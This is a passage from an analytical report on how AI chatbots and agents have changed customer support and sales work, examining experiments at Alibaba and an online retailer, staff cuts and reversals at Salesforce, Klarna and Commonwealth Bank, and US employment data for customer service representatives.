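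The AI resolved 35% of the chats Alibaba gave it, but those were only about 6% of all chats, so it closed roughly 2% of the total by itself. Chats overall became 3.2% shorter, partly because workers had more attention for the conversations the AI could not take. Those conversations became slightly faster and better rated. A 2026 system would presumably close far more, but any company's resolution rate still depends on which contacts it counts.

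The chats that passed to a person were about 20% longer than similar chats without AI. The worked example for autonomous AI assumed that a worker's remaining contacts take 25% longer because they are harder. In these chats the problems were comparable, and the extra time came from the AI's failed attempt before the worker took over. A company whose AI resolves a small share of chats can lose much of its saving to this extra time.

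Faster chats did not automatically make support cheaper for Alibaba either, because it paid these workers by the chat. For standard problems, it paid them even when the AI handled the chat. The time saved therefore went first to the workers, who could fit more chats into a shift. To lower its cost per contact, Alibaba would have to cut the rate per chat or stop paying workers for chats the AI closed.

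### Seven experiments in online retail

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, studied sales at a large cross-border shopping platform. The platform added generative AI to seven parts of its business between September 2023 and June 2024, and tested each addition by randomly assigning shoppers, or in one case products, to the old or the new version.

| Part of the business | Old version | New version | Effect |
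|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before a purchase | Automatic notice that nobody is available | AI chatbot | Sales +16.3% |
| Search | Basic translation of the query | AI works out what the shopper means | Sales +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Staff-written text, often minimal or missing | AI text added | Sales +2.1% |
| Phone notifications | About 2,000 staff-written messages | 2.7 million AI-written messages | Sales +1.6%, not significant |
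| Titles of Google adverts | Staff-written | AI-rewritten | Sales −4.5%, not significant |
| Disputed card payments | Human agent | AI agent | Success rate +15% |
| Live chat | English-speaking agents without translation | The same agents with AI translation | Customer satisfaction +5.2% |

The platform's analysts supplied the last two results, without tests of statistical significance. One of the researchers works for the platform and two others advised it. The platform's managers also chose parts of the business where they expected AI to do well. The seven results are therefore more useful for comparing uses of AI than for estimating what an average retailer would gain.

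AI raised sales most where the platform had offered shoppers the least. Before AI, shoppers with a question received no answer. Sales rose 6.5% on English-language product pages with descriptions of fewer than 50 words, but did not rise measurably on those with longer descriptions. In the adverts, where AI replaced competent human work, it may have done harm by removing phrases such as "New Arrival" that attract clicks.

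Sales rose because more people bought. Among shoppers who asked a question, about 6.0% of those who got the automatic notice bought something, compared with 7.4% of those who got the chatbot. The amount each buyer spent did not change significantly. Returns and reviews did not get worse, which is some evidence that the chatbot did not lead people to buy things they didn't want.

Fang and colleagues count these extra sales as a productivity gain, even though nobody worked any faster. Their reasoning starts from a standard equation for output:

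Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and α, which is between 0 and 1, reflects how much capital contributes. A is total factor productivity, which covers everything that affects output apart from the amounts of capital and labour. If K and L stay the same and Y rises by 16.3%, A must also have risen by 16.3%. Prices were the same for both groups of shoppers, so revenue was higher because the platform sold more.

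The calculation treats the cost of developing and running the AI as negligible and covers only the part of the business in the experiment. If the platform sells more, someone has to pack and deliver the extra orders, and some of the new buyers will contact support. Any new jobs could therefore appear in warehouses and after-sales service, which are usually cost centres, while selling needs no more people.

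The chatbot's 16% gain is similar in size to the 15% gain at the software company, but faster support agents save the company money only if it employs fewer of them or avoids hiring more as it grows. The retailer got its extra revenue without changing anyone's job. This fits the budgeting argument, which gives managers a reason to cut support but little reason to add sales jobs.

The phone notifications are an extreme case. One or two employees used to spend several hours a month writing a few dozen messages. In the experiment, AI wrote more than a thousand times as many distinct messages as the human-written group received. The volume of work grew by more than Levie's hundredfold, but the company didn't need more writers.

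### The same chatbot before and after a purchase

Pre-sale and after-sales chatbots can use the same technology and may even answer the same questions. A good answer about delivery times might persuade a shopper to buy. Once the customer has paid, the company already has the revenue and gains mainly by answering the same question cheaply. Good after-sales service may also bring the customer back, but neither Alibaba trial measured later purchases, so the results would not show any sales lost through the autonomous system's lower ratings.

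The retailer had reserved its human agents for after-sales problems because these were more urgent, so its pre-sale chatbot did work that nobody had been doing and replaced no one. The result could be different at a company that already employs people to answer shoppers' questions. Fang and colleagues also tested this case, by sending some shoppers to human agents and others to a chatbot that passed unresolved questions to a person.

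The chatbot alone sold 3.7% more than human agents alone, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The uncertainty range runs from about 6% less to 14% more. A company that replaced its pre-sale agents with this chatbot would probably see little change in sales and would save the agents' wages, so it would be using AI to cut costs in a function that brings in revenue.

There is some evidence for keeping human agents alongside the chatbot. Sales were 25.0% higher with the chatbot and human backup than with the automatic notice, and 11.5% higher than with human agents alone, though the second result is weakly significant. Compared with the chatbot alone, human backup added about 15 cents of sales per shopper who asked a question. If the platform keeps 20% of each sale as margin and one in ten of these shoppers needs a person, each conversation with an agent earns about 30 cents. An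 agent is then worth employing only if a conversation costs less than that. On more expensive products, the same percentage increase could easily pay for the agent.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a newer trial by Javo, which tested its own AI sales agent on 100 websites between May and September 2026. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with the agent than without one. Of the visitors who engaged with the AI, 11.26% bought something, compared with 11.20% of those who engaged with human sales associates, and each AI conversation cost 1.8% as much as a human one. Javo has an obvious interest in these figures. But if they are even roughly right, an online shop could use AI to answer every visitor for less than it now spends on having people answer a few, and human associates would be hard to justify for routine sales.

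AI does less well at some other work that brings in money. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans, and found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones. Handing the calls to human callers after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers whom AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss further payments. The researchers suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. Answering a question about a product someone already wants is easier, so the retail results may not carry over to sales that depend on persuasion or commitment.

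### Where the extra sales come from

Sales effects are harder to detect than time savings. Alibaba needed only 647 workers to show that its autonomous system shortened chats, because every chat has a length to measure. In the retail experiment, only 0.16% of people who saw a notification bought something. Even with 13.7 million people, the researchers could not tell whether a 1.6% rise in sales was real, and few companies have that many customers to experiment on. A manager can probably see within weeks whether AI saves time in support, but may never be sure what it contributes to sales.

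A clear increase in one company's sales can also come at another's expense, as when a chatbot's quick answer keeps a shopper from buying the same phone case on another website. Fang and colleagues found no sign that shoppers were spending less elsewhere on the same platform, but they could not check whether shoppers had just bought sooner or what happened to rival shops. If rivals add chatbots too, the Red Queen effect could cancel some of the gain. In support, by contrast, an agent who finishes a chat four minutes sooner saves those minutes whatever competitors do.

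One laboratory-style result suggests that AI shopping assistants do not always create new purchases. In the book-shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book and then decided whether to keep it or take a dollar in cash. The researchers had predicted that conversational assistants would sell more books, but between 30% and 39% of people kept theirs, depending on the version they used, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is consistent with the retailer's result, because the retailer compared its chatbot with no answer at all.

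### Trials with human salespeople

Online retail involves little personal selling, and there are few experiments on people who sell for a living. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one at a telemarketing company, which randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents working with or without an AI chatbot. The AI identified promising customers, and the agents tried to sell them credit cards by phone. According to the researchers' summary in NIM Marketing Intelligence Review's *Generative AI*, more skilled agents benefited more, the reverse of the pattern in customer support.

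The difference probably comes from which part of the job AI took over. In support, it supplied answers that experts already knew and novices didn't. In telemarketing, it did the preliminary work and left the difficult conversations to people, so agents who were good at those conversations gained more. If the telemarketing result holds beyond the 40 agents studied, a sales manager might want more strong sellers and fewer beginners, even while total sales grow.

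In *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, Bloom and Moore (2026) registered a larger trial covering thousands of sales and support workers at one large technology firm. The trial randomly gave some of them AI tools, including assistants that listen to calls and make suggestions. Everyone who deals with a given customer is in the same group, so the researchers can track the customer's business as well as the worker. They also plan to examine which customers benefit when AI gives the firm spare capacity. Their planned outcomes include pitches made, deals won and staff departures, but not headcount.

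## Salesforce: fewer support staff, more salespeople

The field experiments measured time saved and sales gained, but not how many people each company later employed. The best-known company said to have moved staff from support to sales is Salesforce, a US firm that sells software for managing both functions. At the end of August 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that the company's AI system, Agentforce, had let him shrink the support team. Mitchell (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*, quotes him as saying it went "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads". He also said that AI was now calling back sales leads that staff had never had time for.

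### Where the 4,000 jobs went

Benioff called the change a rebalancing, while many news reports described it as 4,000 job cuts. According to Particle News' *Salesforce cuts 4000 support jobs as AI handles half of customer conversations*, he said headcount was shifting towards sales, and the company said it had stopped replacing support engineers who left. Neither statement shows how many of the 4,000 workers Salesforce dismissed, how many it moved and how many left.

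Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce* reports that the reduction took eight months. At the 60% annual turnover typical of contact centres, a hiring freeze alone would have removed about 3,000 of 9,000 people in that time, and technical support engineers probably leave less often. So if Benioff's numbers are right, this rough estimate implies that Salesforce dismissed or moved at least 1,000 people.

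Benioff's numbers may not be right. On an earnings call a few days after the podcast, he put the old support team at 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 or 9,000, "whatever the number is" (Salesforce, 2025). If 5,000 remained, the reduction was between 1,000 and 4,000. A JPMorgan analyst then described a cut of close to 40% and asked about the support roles Salesforce was turning into sales roles. Benioff answered at length but did not say how many people had made that move.

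The annual report from Salesforce (2026) records $586 million of restructuring costs for the year to January 2026, mainly for severance, employee transitions and benefits. The total covers every function and includes some data centre closures. Two years earlier, before Agentforce existed, the equivalent cost was $988 million, so Salesforce was already cutting jobs for other reasons.

### The AI agent on the help site

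Salesforce put Agentforce on its help site in October 2024. The system searches the company's help content and writes answers to customers' questions. Salesforce uses it for simple and repetitive requests and leaves complex cases to its support engineers. By mid-2025 it worked in seven languages, which covered over 94% of the company's cases. Basic support comes with a subscription, but customers pay extra for priority access or a dedicated team, so support is partly a revenue centre.

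Accounts differ on how often the AI hands customers over to a person. In *Salesforce Crosses 1 Million Agentforce Conversations*, Bernard Slowey, the executive responsible for the help site, says the rate fell from 26% at launch to 5%. VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load* reports that the team at first celebrated a rate of only 1%, then raised it to 5% because customers did better with more handovers. The two accounts may describe different months. As the second suggests, a low handover rate can mean that customers the AI can't help aren't reaching a person.

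The published resolution rate has mostly fallen. Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* put it at 84% after six months, and Benioff gave 77% on the September 2025 call, after 1.4 million conversations. Engage Evolution's *Agentforce’s 2.6M Support Chats at 63% Resolution Set the Benchmark* (2026) put it at 63% by April 2026, after 2.6 million. Salesforce probably changed what it counts between the last two figures, because if both are averages since launch, the AI resolved fewer than half of the conversations in between. CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* later gave a rate of 70% for 4.3 million inquiries.

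Salesforce's *Agentforce for customer support* gives a resolution rate of about 76% and a handover rate of 5%, which leaves about 19% of inquiries neither resolved nor passed to a person. It is unclear what happened to these customers. Some may have given up, and others may have opened a case by another route. Some conversations counted as resolved may not have solved the customer's problem either. CX Today notes that the 70% figure has not been independently audited, and advises buyers to ask how often customers come back with the same issue.

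Benioff said that customers rated AI and human support about equally, whereas at Alibaba ratings fell sharply when the AI finished a chat alone. Salesforce's equal ratings do not show equal quality if its human staff handle the harder problems, because customers with those problems are probably less satisfied whoever helps them.

### Could the AI have done 4,000 people's work?

Benioff said that in nine months the AI and the human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations. The AI resolved 77% of its conversations, or about 39% of the total. If every conversation took the same amount of work, Salesforce could manage with about 39% fewer staff, close to the 44% reduction he described.

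But the conversations almost certainly did not all take the same amount of work. A support team of 5,000 to 9,000 people that handles 1.5 million conversations in nine months averages only about one per person per working day. Some of the staff presumably do other work, but the typical human case must still be long. The AI takes the simple questions. If a person would have needed 20 minutes for each question the AI resolved, it replaced the work of about 300 people. For it to have replaced the work of 4,000, each question would have had to take a person more than four and a half hours.

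Many of the AI's conversations may not have replaced human work, because customers with a quick question could already search the help site. VentureBeat reports a 5% reduction in support load, although that figure may not cover the whole period of the cuts.

The claimed savings are also smaller than the claimed cut in staff. *Salesforce 'Needs Less Heads,' So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* (Shein, 2025) reports that support costs have fallen 17% since the start of 2025. If the team shrank by 44%, the cost per remaining employee would have risen by about half. The cost of running the AI could explain this, or people may have left gradually, so that the full savings had not yet built up. But the gap could also mean that the team shrank by much less than 4,000.

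On the September call, Benioff said AI could not take over the whole support channel because its accuracy was "probably about in the 90s", and that people still had to deal with the cases it passed on. AI probably accounts for some of the reduction in support staff. The rest could have come from tools that help human agents work faster, or from a decision to run support with fewer people.

### Old leads and new salespeople

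Benioff said on the podcast that 100 million people had contacted Salesforce over 26 years and never got a call back. On the earnings call, he put the number between 20 and 100 million. TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs* reports that the AI was processing about 10,000 leads a week. At that rate, the backlog would take between 38 and 190 years to clear, so in practice the AI is useful mainly for people making new inquiries. Benioff said that in its first seven weeks it had talked to tens of thousands of them, booked appointments with human sales staff and helped to close deals.

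This system and the online retailer's pre-sale chatbot both did work that nobody had been doing, but only this system also creates work for people, because someone has to attend the appointments.

However, it cannot explain the sales hiring that Salesforce reported at the same time. Miguel Milano, then chief revenue officer, said on the same call that at the end of July 2025 the company had 20% more account executives, the salespeople who manage customers and close deals, than a year before. The AI had been contacting leads for only about two weeks by then. Milano attributed the hiring to small and mid-sized customers buying quickly and to the long list of products Salesforce was about to release for the larger team to sell. He described faster hiring and training, and did not mention transfers from support. New account executives take six to 18 months to reach full productivity, so Salesforce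 must have been hiring for sales it expected later.

A year later, on the August 2026 call, Benioff said Salesforce had 15,000 account executives (Salesforce, 2026). If the earlier 20% rise ended near that level, it added about 2,500 people. He gave no growth rate for the intervening year, so it isn't clear whether the expansion continued.

### What the accounts show

Salesforce does not publish separate figures for support costs or support headcount. The closest line in its accounts is the cost of subscriptions and support, which covers support staff, data centres and other costs of running the software. The table compares this cost with sales and marketing costs, using the annual report and the July 2026 results from Salesforce (2026).

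| | Year to January 2025 | Year to January 2026 | Change | February to July 2026, against a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $37.9 billion | $41.5 billion | +10% | +12% |
| Cost of subscriptions and support | $6.2 billion | $6.8 billion | +10% | +22% |
| Sales and marketing | $13.3 billion | $14.3 billion | +8% | +11% |

The cost line that includes support rose as fast as revenue in the year of the cuts, and then faster. The claimed saving could still be real. If each of 4,000 jobs cost $75,000, the saving would be $300 million a year, or about 4% of the line, and growth in computing costs could easily hide it. But Salesforce attributes the 2025 increase in its total cost of revenue, which also includes consulting work for customers, mainly to employee costs. That is surprising if it had just removed almost half of its support team. For early 2026, Salesforce's *Quarterly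 Report 10-Q* (2026) instead attributes the increase to the cost of delivering the service and accounting charges from the purchase of Informatica, a data management company.

Salesforce's spending on sales and marketing grew slightly more slowly than its revenue in both periods. The extra account executives therefore show up at most as steady growth in that spending, not as a shift in the company's overall spending towards sales.

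Total headcount rose from about 76,400 in January 2025 to 83,334 a year later, but Salesforce bought Informatica in between and does not say how many of the additional employees came with it.

The quarterly report also gives Salesforce's expectations for spending on each function, which do not divide neatly between cost centres and revenue centres. Salesforce expects research and development spending to stay at the same share of revenue, because it will reinvest the savings from AI in developing products faster. It expects sales and marketing spending to take a smaller share over time, partly because AI will make salespeople more productive, and it expects the same of administration. Sales jobs can still grow if revenue grows quickly enough.

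The larger sales team has not yet produced much faster growth. Revenue grew 11% in the quarter to July 2026, but only about 6% without Informatica, compared with 10% a year earlier. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives 13% for the following quarter, or about 8% without Informatica. Two more acquisitions that Salesforce expected to complete in that quarter may have contributed. However, subscription revenue lags behind new orders, which Salesforce says were growing at their fastest rate in four years.

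### Salesforce as its own advertisement

Salesforce sells the system that it credits with the savings. Its *Customer Zero* page, aimed at potential buyers, displays the help site's weekly results next to a study that Salesforce commissioned. On the September call, Benioff presented the support cut as something customers could copy. Promoting the system gave him a reason to credit AI with as much of the reduction as possible, and to choose the highest of several figures for the old team's size. But in *AI Agents Drive 4,000 Job Cuts in Salesforce Support Division*, Morgan recalls him telling a summit only weeks before the call that AI would not wipe out white-collar jobs.

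A fair test would compare Salesforce with a similar software company that grew at the same rate without an AI agent. The closest comparison came from the JPMorgan analyst, who said other software companies had kept their support headcount flat and asked what was holding them back. Benioff suggested timing, fear and bad advice from rival executives. Salesforce may also have had more support staff than it needed, or counted them differently. If the other companies were growing, their flat headcount may also have been a saving from AI, made without dismissing anyone.

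Many Salesforce customers pay for its support software per user, so they should need fewer licences if they were cutting support staff as deeply as Benioff said he had. He told investors in August 2026 that the number of licences had risen over the past year. New customers could account for the rise, but it gives little sign that existing customers had made similar cuts.

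## Klarna and Commonwealth Bank: support cuts that were partly reversed

Eighteen months before Benioff described the cuts at Salesforce, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that AI was doing the work of 700 support agents. In 2025 it began hiring people for support again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew a smaller cut within a month of announcing it. Both companies kept automating, and by mid-2026 the bank was reportedly replacing support workers again.

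### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, so customers contact it about refunds, returns and payment dates. In February 2024 it published first-month results for an assistant built on OpenAI's technology. According to the announcement, reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and that customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million (Fortune, 2024).

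A rough calculation suggests that Klarna's figure of 700 agents is believable, more so than Salesforce's 4,000. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, which is a month's work for 2,800 people at 150 hours each. Klarna claimed only a quarter of that. Agents often handle several chats at once, and the 11 minutes may include waiting time, which could explain the difference.

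Most of those agents would not have been Klarna employees, because the company bought most of its support from outsourcing vendors. Klarna's own headcount also fell, from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, according to its share listing prospectus. The company made this reduction mainly by not replacing people who left. The assistant probably explains little of the fall, since vendors' staff had done most of the work it took over. Fortune describes engineers as the exception to Klarna's reluctance to hire, so the hiring policy did match the common forecast in one respect.

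### Klarna hires people again

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when it organised support, and that quality had suffered. He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. Klarna started with a small pilot in which new agents worked remotely on flexible hours, alongside the existing AI assistant.

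His admission is hard to reconcile with the first month's results, when satisfaction was level and fewer customers had to contact support again. Averages may have hidden the problem if most chats were simple and went well, while customers with a disputed payment or a suspected fraud got poor service. These customers have the most reason to leave. Service may also have got worse later, as fewer people remained to handle difficult cases.

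The assistant's workload kept growing after the change of course, though slowly. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski told investors that it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). It had done the work of 700 agents in its first month, so the figure rose only 22% over the next 21 months. The assistant presumably handled the easy conversations from the start, and some of the later increase may just reflect growth in Klarna's business.

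Klarna also cites revenue per employee, which had tripled since the third quarter of 2022. Payment Expert (2025) reports that revenue grew 108% over the same period while operating expenses rose 2%. Even with no change in headcount, revenue per employee would have doubled, so sales growth contributed more to the increase than the smaller workforce did. Revenue grew, in line with the forecast, but total employment did not.

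Klarna's 2026 results give little sign that poor support had driven away large numbers of customers. Klarna (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $1.042 billion, up 27% on a year earlier, and a 24% rise in revenue per active consumer. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reports that growth slowed to 12% in the third quarter, and wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026) reports that Klarna missed profit expectations. These totals also depend on lending, merchants and consumer spending, so a moderate loss of customers could easily go unnoticed. Klarna had also been hiring human agents for more than a year by then.

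### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, introduced an AI voice bot in June 2025 to sort incoming calls. In late July it announced that it would cut 45 jobs on its phone lines. Information Age reported at the time that the bank would later cut another 45 jobs among staff who answer online messages. The bank justified the phone cuts by saying that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

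Even if that was correct, 2,000 calls a week is not much work for 45 people. If each agent spends 30 hours a week on calls, 45 agents provide 1,350 hours, so the calls would have had to average about 40 minutes each to fill that time. If they lasted a more ordinary eight minutes, the bot would have saved the work of about nine agents. Some of the 45 jobs may have been part-time, and the bank may have expected the bot to improve, but the published figure falls far short of justifying the cut.

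The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank workers, disputed the figure. The union's *WIN* says members reported that call volumes were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and directing team leaders to answer calls. It also says the bank refused to be open about call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union had an interest in saving the jobs, but the bank eventually conceded that calls had risen, according to an Australian Financial Review report cited in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

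Both accounts could be true. A bot could divert 2,000 calls a week while something else, such as a change in fees or a wave of scams, adds 3,000. The bank would then be right that the bot reduced calls, but wrong to conclude that it needed fewer agents, because staffing depends on how many calls still reach people. The bot may also have caused some of the extra calls by failing to help customers who then rang again. Brunskill cites an ABC News report to that effect, but a rise in calls after the bot's introduction doesn't prove that the bot caused it.

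On 21 August the bank withdrew the 45 redundancies and apologised to the staff. In a statement quoted by the Cootamundra Herald, it said its original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) reports that staff could keep their jobs, move to other work in the bank or leave voluntarily. The bank's statement referred to the phone jobs, not the 45 messaging jobs.

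The bank had announced the cut less than two months after the bot went live, too soon to tell a lasting fall in calls from a quiet spell. ITPro concludes that companies should wait a few months before making redundancies.

### Commonwealth Bank in 2026

A year later the bank was relying on AI much more. In July 2026 it announced a service platform, built with Microsoft, that handles over two million phone and message conversations a month (Tarre, 2026, *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*). By May, the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten customer conversations without human help, according to Information Age. Brunskill gives a narrower version of this figure, in which the messaging channel resolved about 85% of self-service messaging interactions. The 85% figure excludes phone calls, and it might count a conversation as resolved when the customer abandons the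 chat and phones instead.

The same month, Bloomberg reported that the bank had cut hundreds of chat workers employed by Nutun, an outsourcing vendor in Johannesburg. One person familiar with the work put the saving at tens of millions of dollars a year, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *'AI's Decimation of Call Center Jobs Has Begun'*. The bank replied that it had added more than 140 roles at its Australian contact centres in the previous six months. If both statements are true, the bank's own support headcount grew while the total number of people supporting its customers probably fell.

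The bank may have found it easier to cut the vendor's staff. Written chats are simpler to automate than phone calls, and the bank can reduce a contract without declaring its own employees redundant, the step that started the 2025 dispute. UC Today's *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents* (2026) points out that the Australian hiring does not help the workers at Nutun.

Most of the jobs the bank cut from its own payroll in 2026 were outside customer support. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) lists about 300 early in the year, mostly in technology, then 176 technology and engineering roles in July and 172 more technology roles in September. The union counted more than 1,000 cuts so far that year. The bank said more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other jobs there. The union also accused the bank of advertising similar roles in India,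 which the bank denied.

It is unclear how much of this was due to AI. *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) reports that 43 of the roughly 120 jobs cut in one round that year were at the bank's subsidiary Bankwest, and that automation directly affected only six of those 43. The Bankwest cuts included mobile lending managers, who bring in revenue by arranging loans. The bank was therefore cutting some jobs that generate income while adding jobs in its Australian contact centres, which are cost centres.

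### Costs that appear later

A company that gives support work to AI can see the lower cost per contact almost immediately. The costs of bad support take longer to appear, and the support manager may never have to account for them. Overtime and the hours of team leaders who answer phones may be charged to a different budget from the AI project. Customers who leave reduce next year's revenue, which someone else is responsible for.

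Repeat calls can make the support figures look better. If a bot gives a poor answer in two minutes and the customer has to come back, the company records two cheap contacts for one problem, and its average cost per contact falls. Under the flexible budgeting that Drury describes, the extra contacts would also entitle the support manager to a larger budget, even though poor service caused them.

All the numbers in this example are invented. An internet provider's customers have 100,000 problems a year. When people answer first, a contact costs £5, and 10% of problems need a second contact. When AI answers first, a contact costs £2 on average, including the cases it passes to people, but 30% of problems need a second contact. Poor support also makes more customers leave, and the company loses £400 of future profit for each one who does.

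| | People answer first | AI answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts, including repeats | 110,000 | 130,000 |
| Cost per contact | £5 | £2 |
| Support cost | £550,000 | £260,000 |
| Customers lost through poor support | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Profit lost with them | £400,000 | £800,000 |
| Total cost | £950,000 | £1,060,000 |

The support manager reports a saving of £290,000, but the company is £110,000 worse off. Nearly all the harm comes from the extra 1,000 customers who leave, since the repeat contacts cost only £2 each. The company breaks even at 725 extra departures, or fewer than one for every hundred problems.

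The provider would struggle to notice those departures. If it has 500,000 customers and normally loses 15% of them a year, 75,000 leave anyway, and another 1,000 raises the total by just over 1%. A competitor's price cut could easily do the same. To measure how support affected departures, the company would have to compare customers who dealt with the AI with similar customers who dealt with a person, and follow both groups for months afterwards.

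The result also depends on how much a customer is worth. If each one is worth £200 instead of £400, the AI saves the company £90,000 overall. Where customers can't easily leave, as with the airlines Acemoglu describes, a company may save money with so-so automation that annoys them. Klarna is probably more at risk of losing customers than Commonwealth Bank, because a shopper can choose another way to pay at the next checkout, while changing banks is harder for someone with a mortgage and a salary account. Neither company has given a figure for the customers it lost through poor support, so the losses may have been small and the automation may have paid for itself.

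The bank's mistake became known quickly because its own staff had to do the extra work. They could see the overtime and had a union to report it to. Lost customers are harder to notice, which may be one reason Klarna took more than a year to change its approach.

### Gartner's rehiring forecast

Gartner (2026) predicted in February 2026 that by 2027, half of the companies that attributed headcount cuts to AI would rehire staff for similar work "under different job titles". Gartner did not explain in its announcement how it arrived at that figure.

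Gartner's analysts give two reasons. They think AI isn't mature enough to replace the expertise and judgement of human agents, so companies will need people again as customers expect more. They also say that broader economic conditions, as well as automation, influenced most of the recent cuts. In Gartner's survey, only a fifth of customer service leaders had reduced agent numbers because of AI. The second reason would make rehiring weaker evidence about how well AI works. A company that cut staff in a downturn and blamed AI might hire again when business improved, even if its AI was working well.

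To test Gartner's forecast, someone could list the companies that publicly attributed support cuts to AI by February 2026, then count the people doing similar work for each at the end of 2027, including vendors' staff and regardless of job title. The forecast would be wrong if fewer than half of the companies had added people back. Evidence against it would appear sooner if companies handled more contacts each year with the same reduced staff, without losing more customers than before.

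But the wording is easy to meet, because it doesn't specify how many people a company has to rehire. Klarna would arguably qualify with its small pilot, even though its assistant was doing the work of more agents six months later. Commonwealth Bank's 140 new roles might qualify too, despite the hundreds of jobs lost in Johannesburg. A stricter test would require a company to restore at least half of the jobs it cut. The bank's phone lines would pass, since it withdrew all 45 redundancies there, but its chat service would pass only if new jobs replaced at least half of those lost at Nutun.

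## Where customer service jobs are falling and where they are growing

In the United States, government statistics covering every employer show customer service jobs falling by nearly 5% a year. In the Philippines, where many customer service vendors operate, the industry's own figures still show growth. One company's announcements can't show whether the whole occupation is shrinking. Commonwealth Bank, for example, added support jobs in Australia while its vendor in Johannesburg had fewer.

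### US counts

In 2024 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics named 18 occupations that it thought AI could reasonably be expected to affect. Combined employment in these occupations fell 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total US employment rose 0.8%, according to *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, a Bloomberg report in the Daily Herald. Medical secretary jobs grew along with health care, which offset most of the decline. The other 17 occupations lost 1.6% of their jobs, for the second year running.

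Customer service accounts for most of that loss. The number of representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%. The 18 occupations together have about 10 million jobs, so a 1.6% fall across 17 of them is at most about 160,000 jobs, and customer service makes up roughly four-fifths of that. Some secretarial and sales occupations also shrank, but others in the group must have grown. The figure for "AI-exposed occupations" therefore mainly reflects customer service.

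Two official series show the longer trend. One comes from a survey of employers and includes part-time jobs. Its first figure here is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, and its newest was republished by WageDex, a pay data site. The other, FRED's *Employed full time*, comes from a survey of households and covers only full-time employees.

| | Employer survey, all representatives | Household survey, full-time only |
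|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1,855,000 | 1,556,000 |
| 2020 | 2,833,000 | 1,814,000 |
| 2023 | 2,859,000 | 2,157,000 |
| 2024 | 2,726,000 | 1,936,000 |
| 2025 | 2,596,000 | 1,928,000 |

The number of customer service jobs grew by half between 2002 and 2020, according to the employer count, even as phone menus, websites and offshoring spread. It then levelled off. Both surveys show a fall of about a tenth since 2023.

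In the household survey, nearly all of the loss in customer service jobs came in 2024, while the employer survey shows it in two almost equal steps. The employer survey's method may explain the difference. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), each estimate combines six half-yearly samples from three years. If employers had suddenly cut customer service jobs by 6% in the summer of 2024, only two of the six samples behind the May 2025 estimate would include the change, and the published figure would fall by about 2%. The household survey reflects changes sooner but is noisy. It shows full-time jobs rising 14% in 2015.

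How much of the loss AI can explain depends on when the jobs were lost. Klarna and Salesforce were early to launch AI assistants, in early 2024 and October 2024 respectively. If the household survey's timing is right, much of the fall came before AI agents were common. The fall may partly reflect the end of a hiring boom, since full-time jobs grew 19% between 2020 and 2023 and are now back at about their 2018 level. The employer survey shows no such boom, though its smoothing could have hidden one.

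### The official projection

In its newest ten-year projection, published in August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects customer service representative jobs to fall 5%, from 2,666,000 in 2025 to 2,524,100 in 2035, while total US employment grows by 3.5% (*Customer Service Representatives*). This count is slightly higher than the employer survey's because it covers more kinds of worker. Only cashiers and general office clerks lose more jobs in the bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines*. The bureau expects self-service systems and mobile apps to take over more of the simple tasks, especially in retail, and some companies to keep in-house centres for complex inquiries.

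A loss of 141,800 jobs over ten years averages about 14,000 a year. The employer survey recorded a loss nine times as large in the latest year.

Earlier projections also underestimated the decline. MyFuture's *Customer Service Representatives* reports a projected 2% fall from 2019 to 2029 because of automation and self-service. Contact Center Pipeline's *THE FUTURE* reports the bureau's projection for the next decade, a fall from 2.98 million jobs in 2022 to 2.82 million in 2032. By 2025 the number was down to 2.67 million, so in three years the occupation had lost almost twice as many jobs as the bureau projected for the whole decade.

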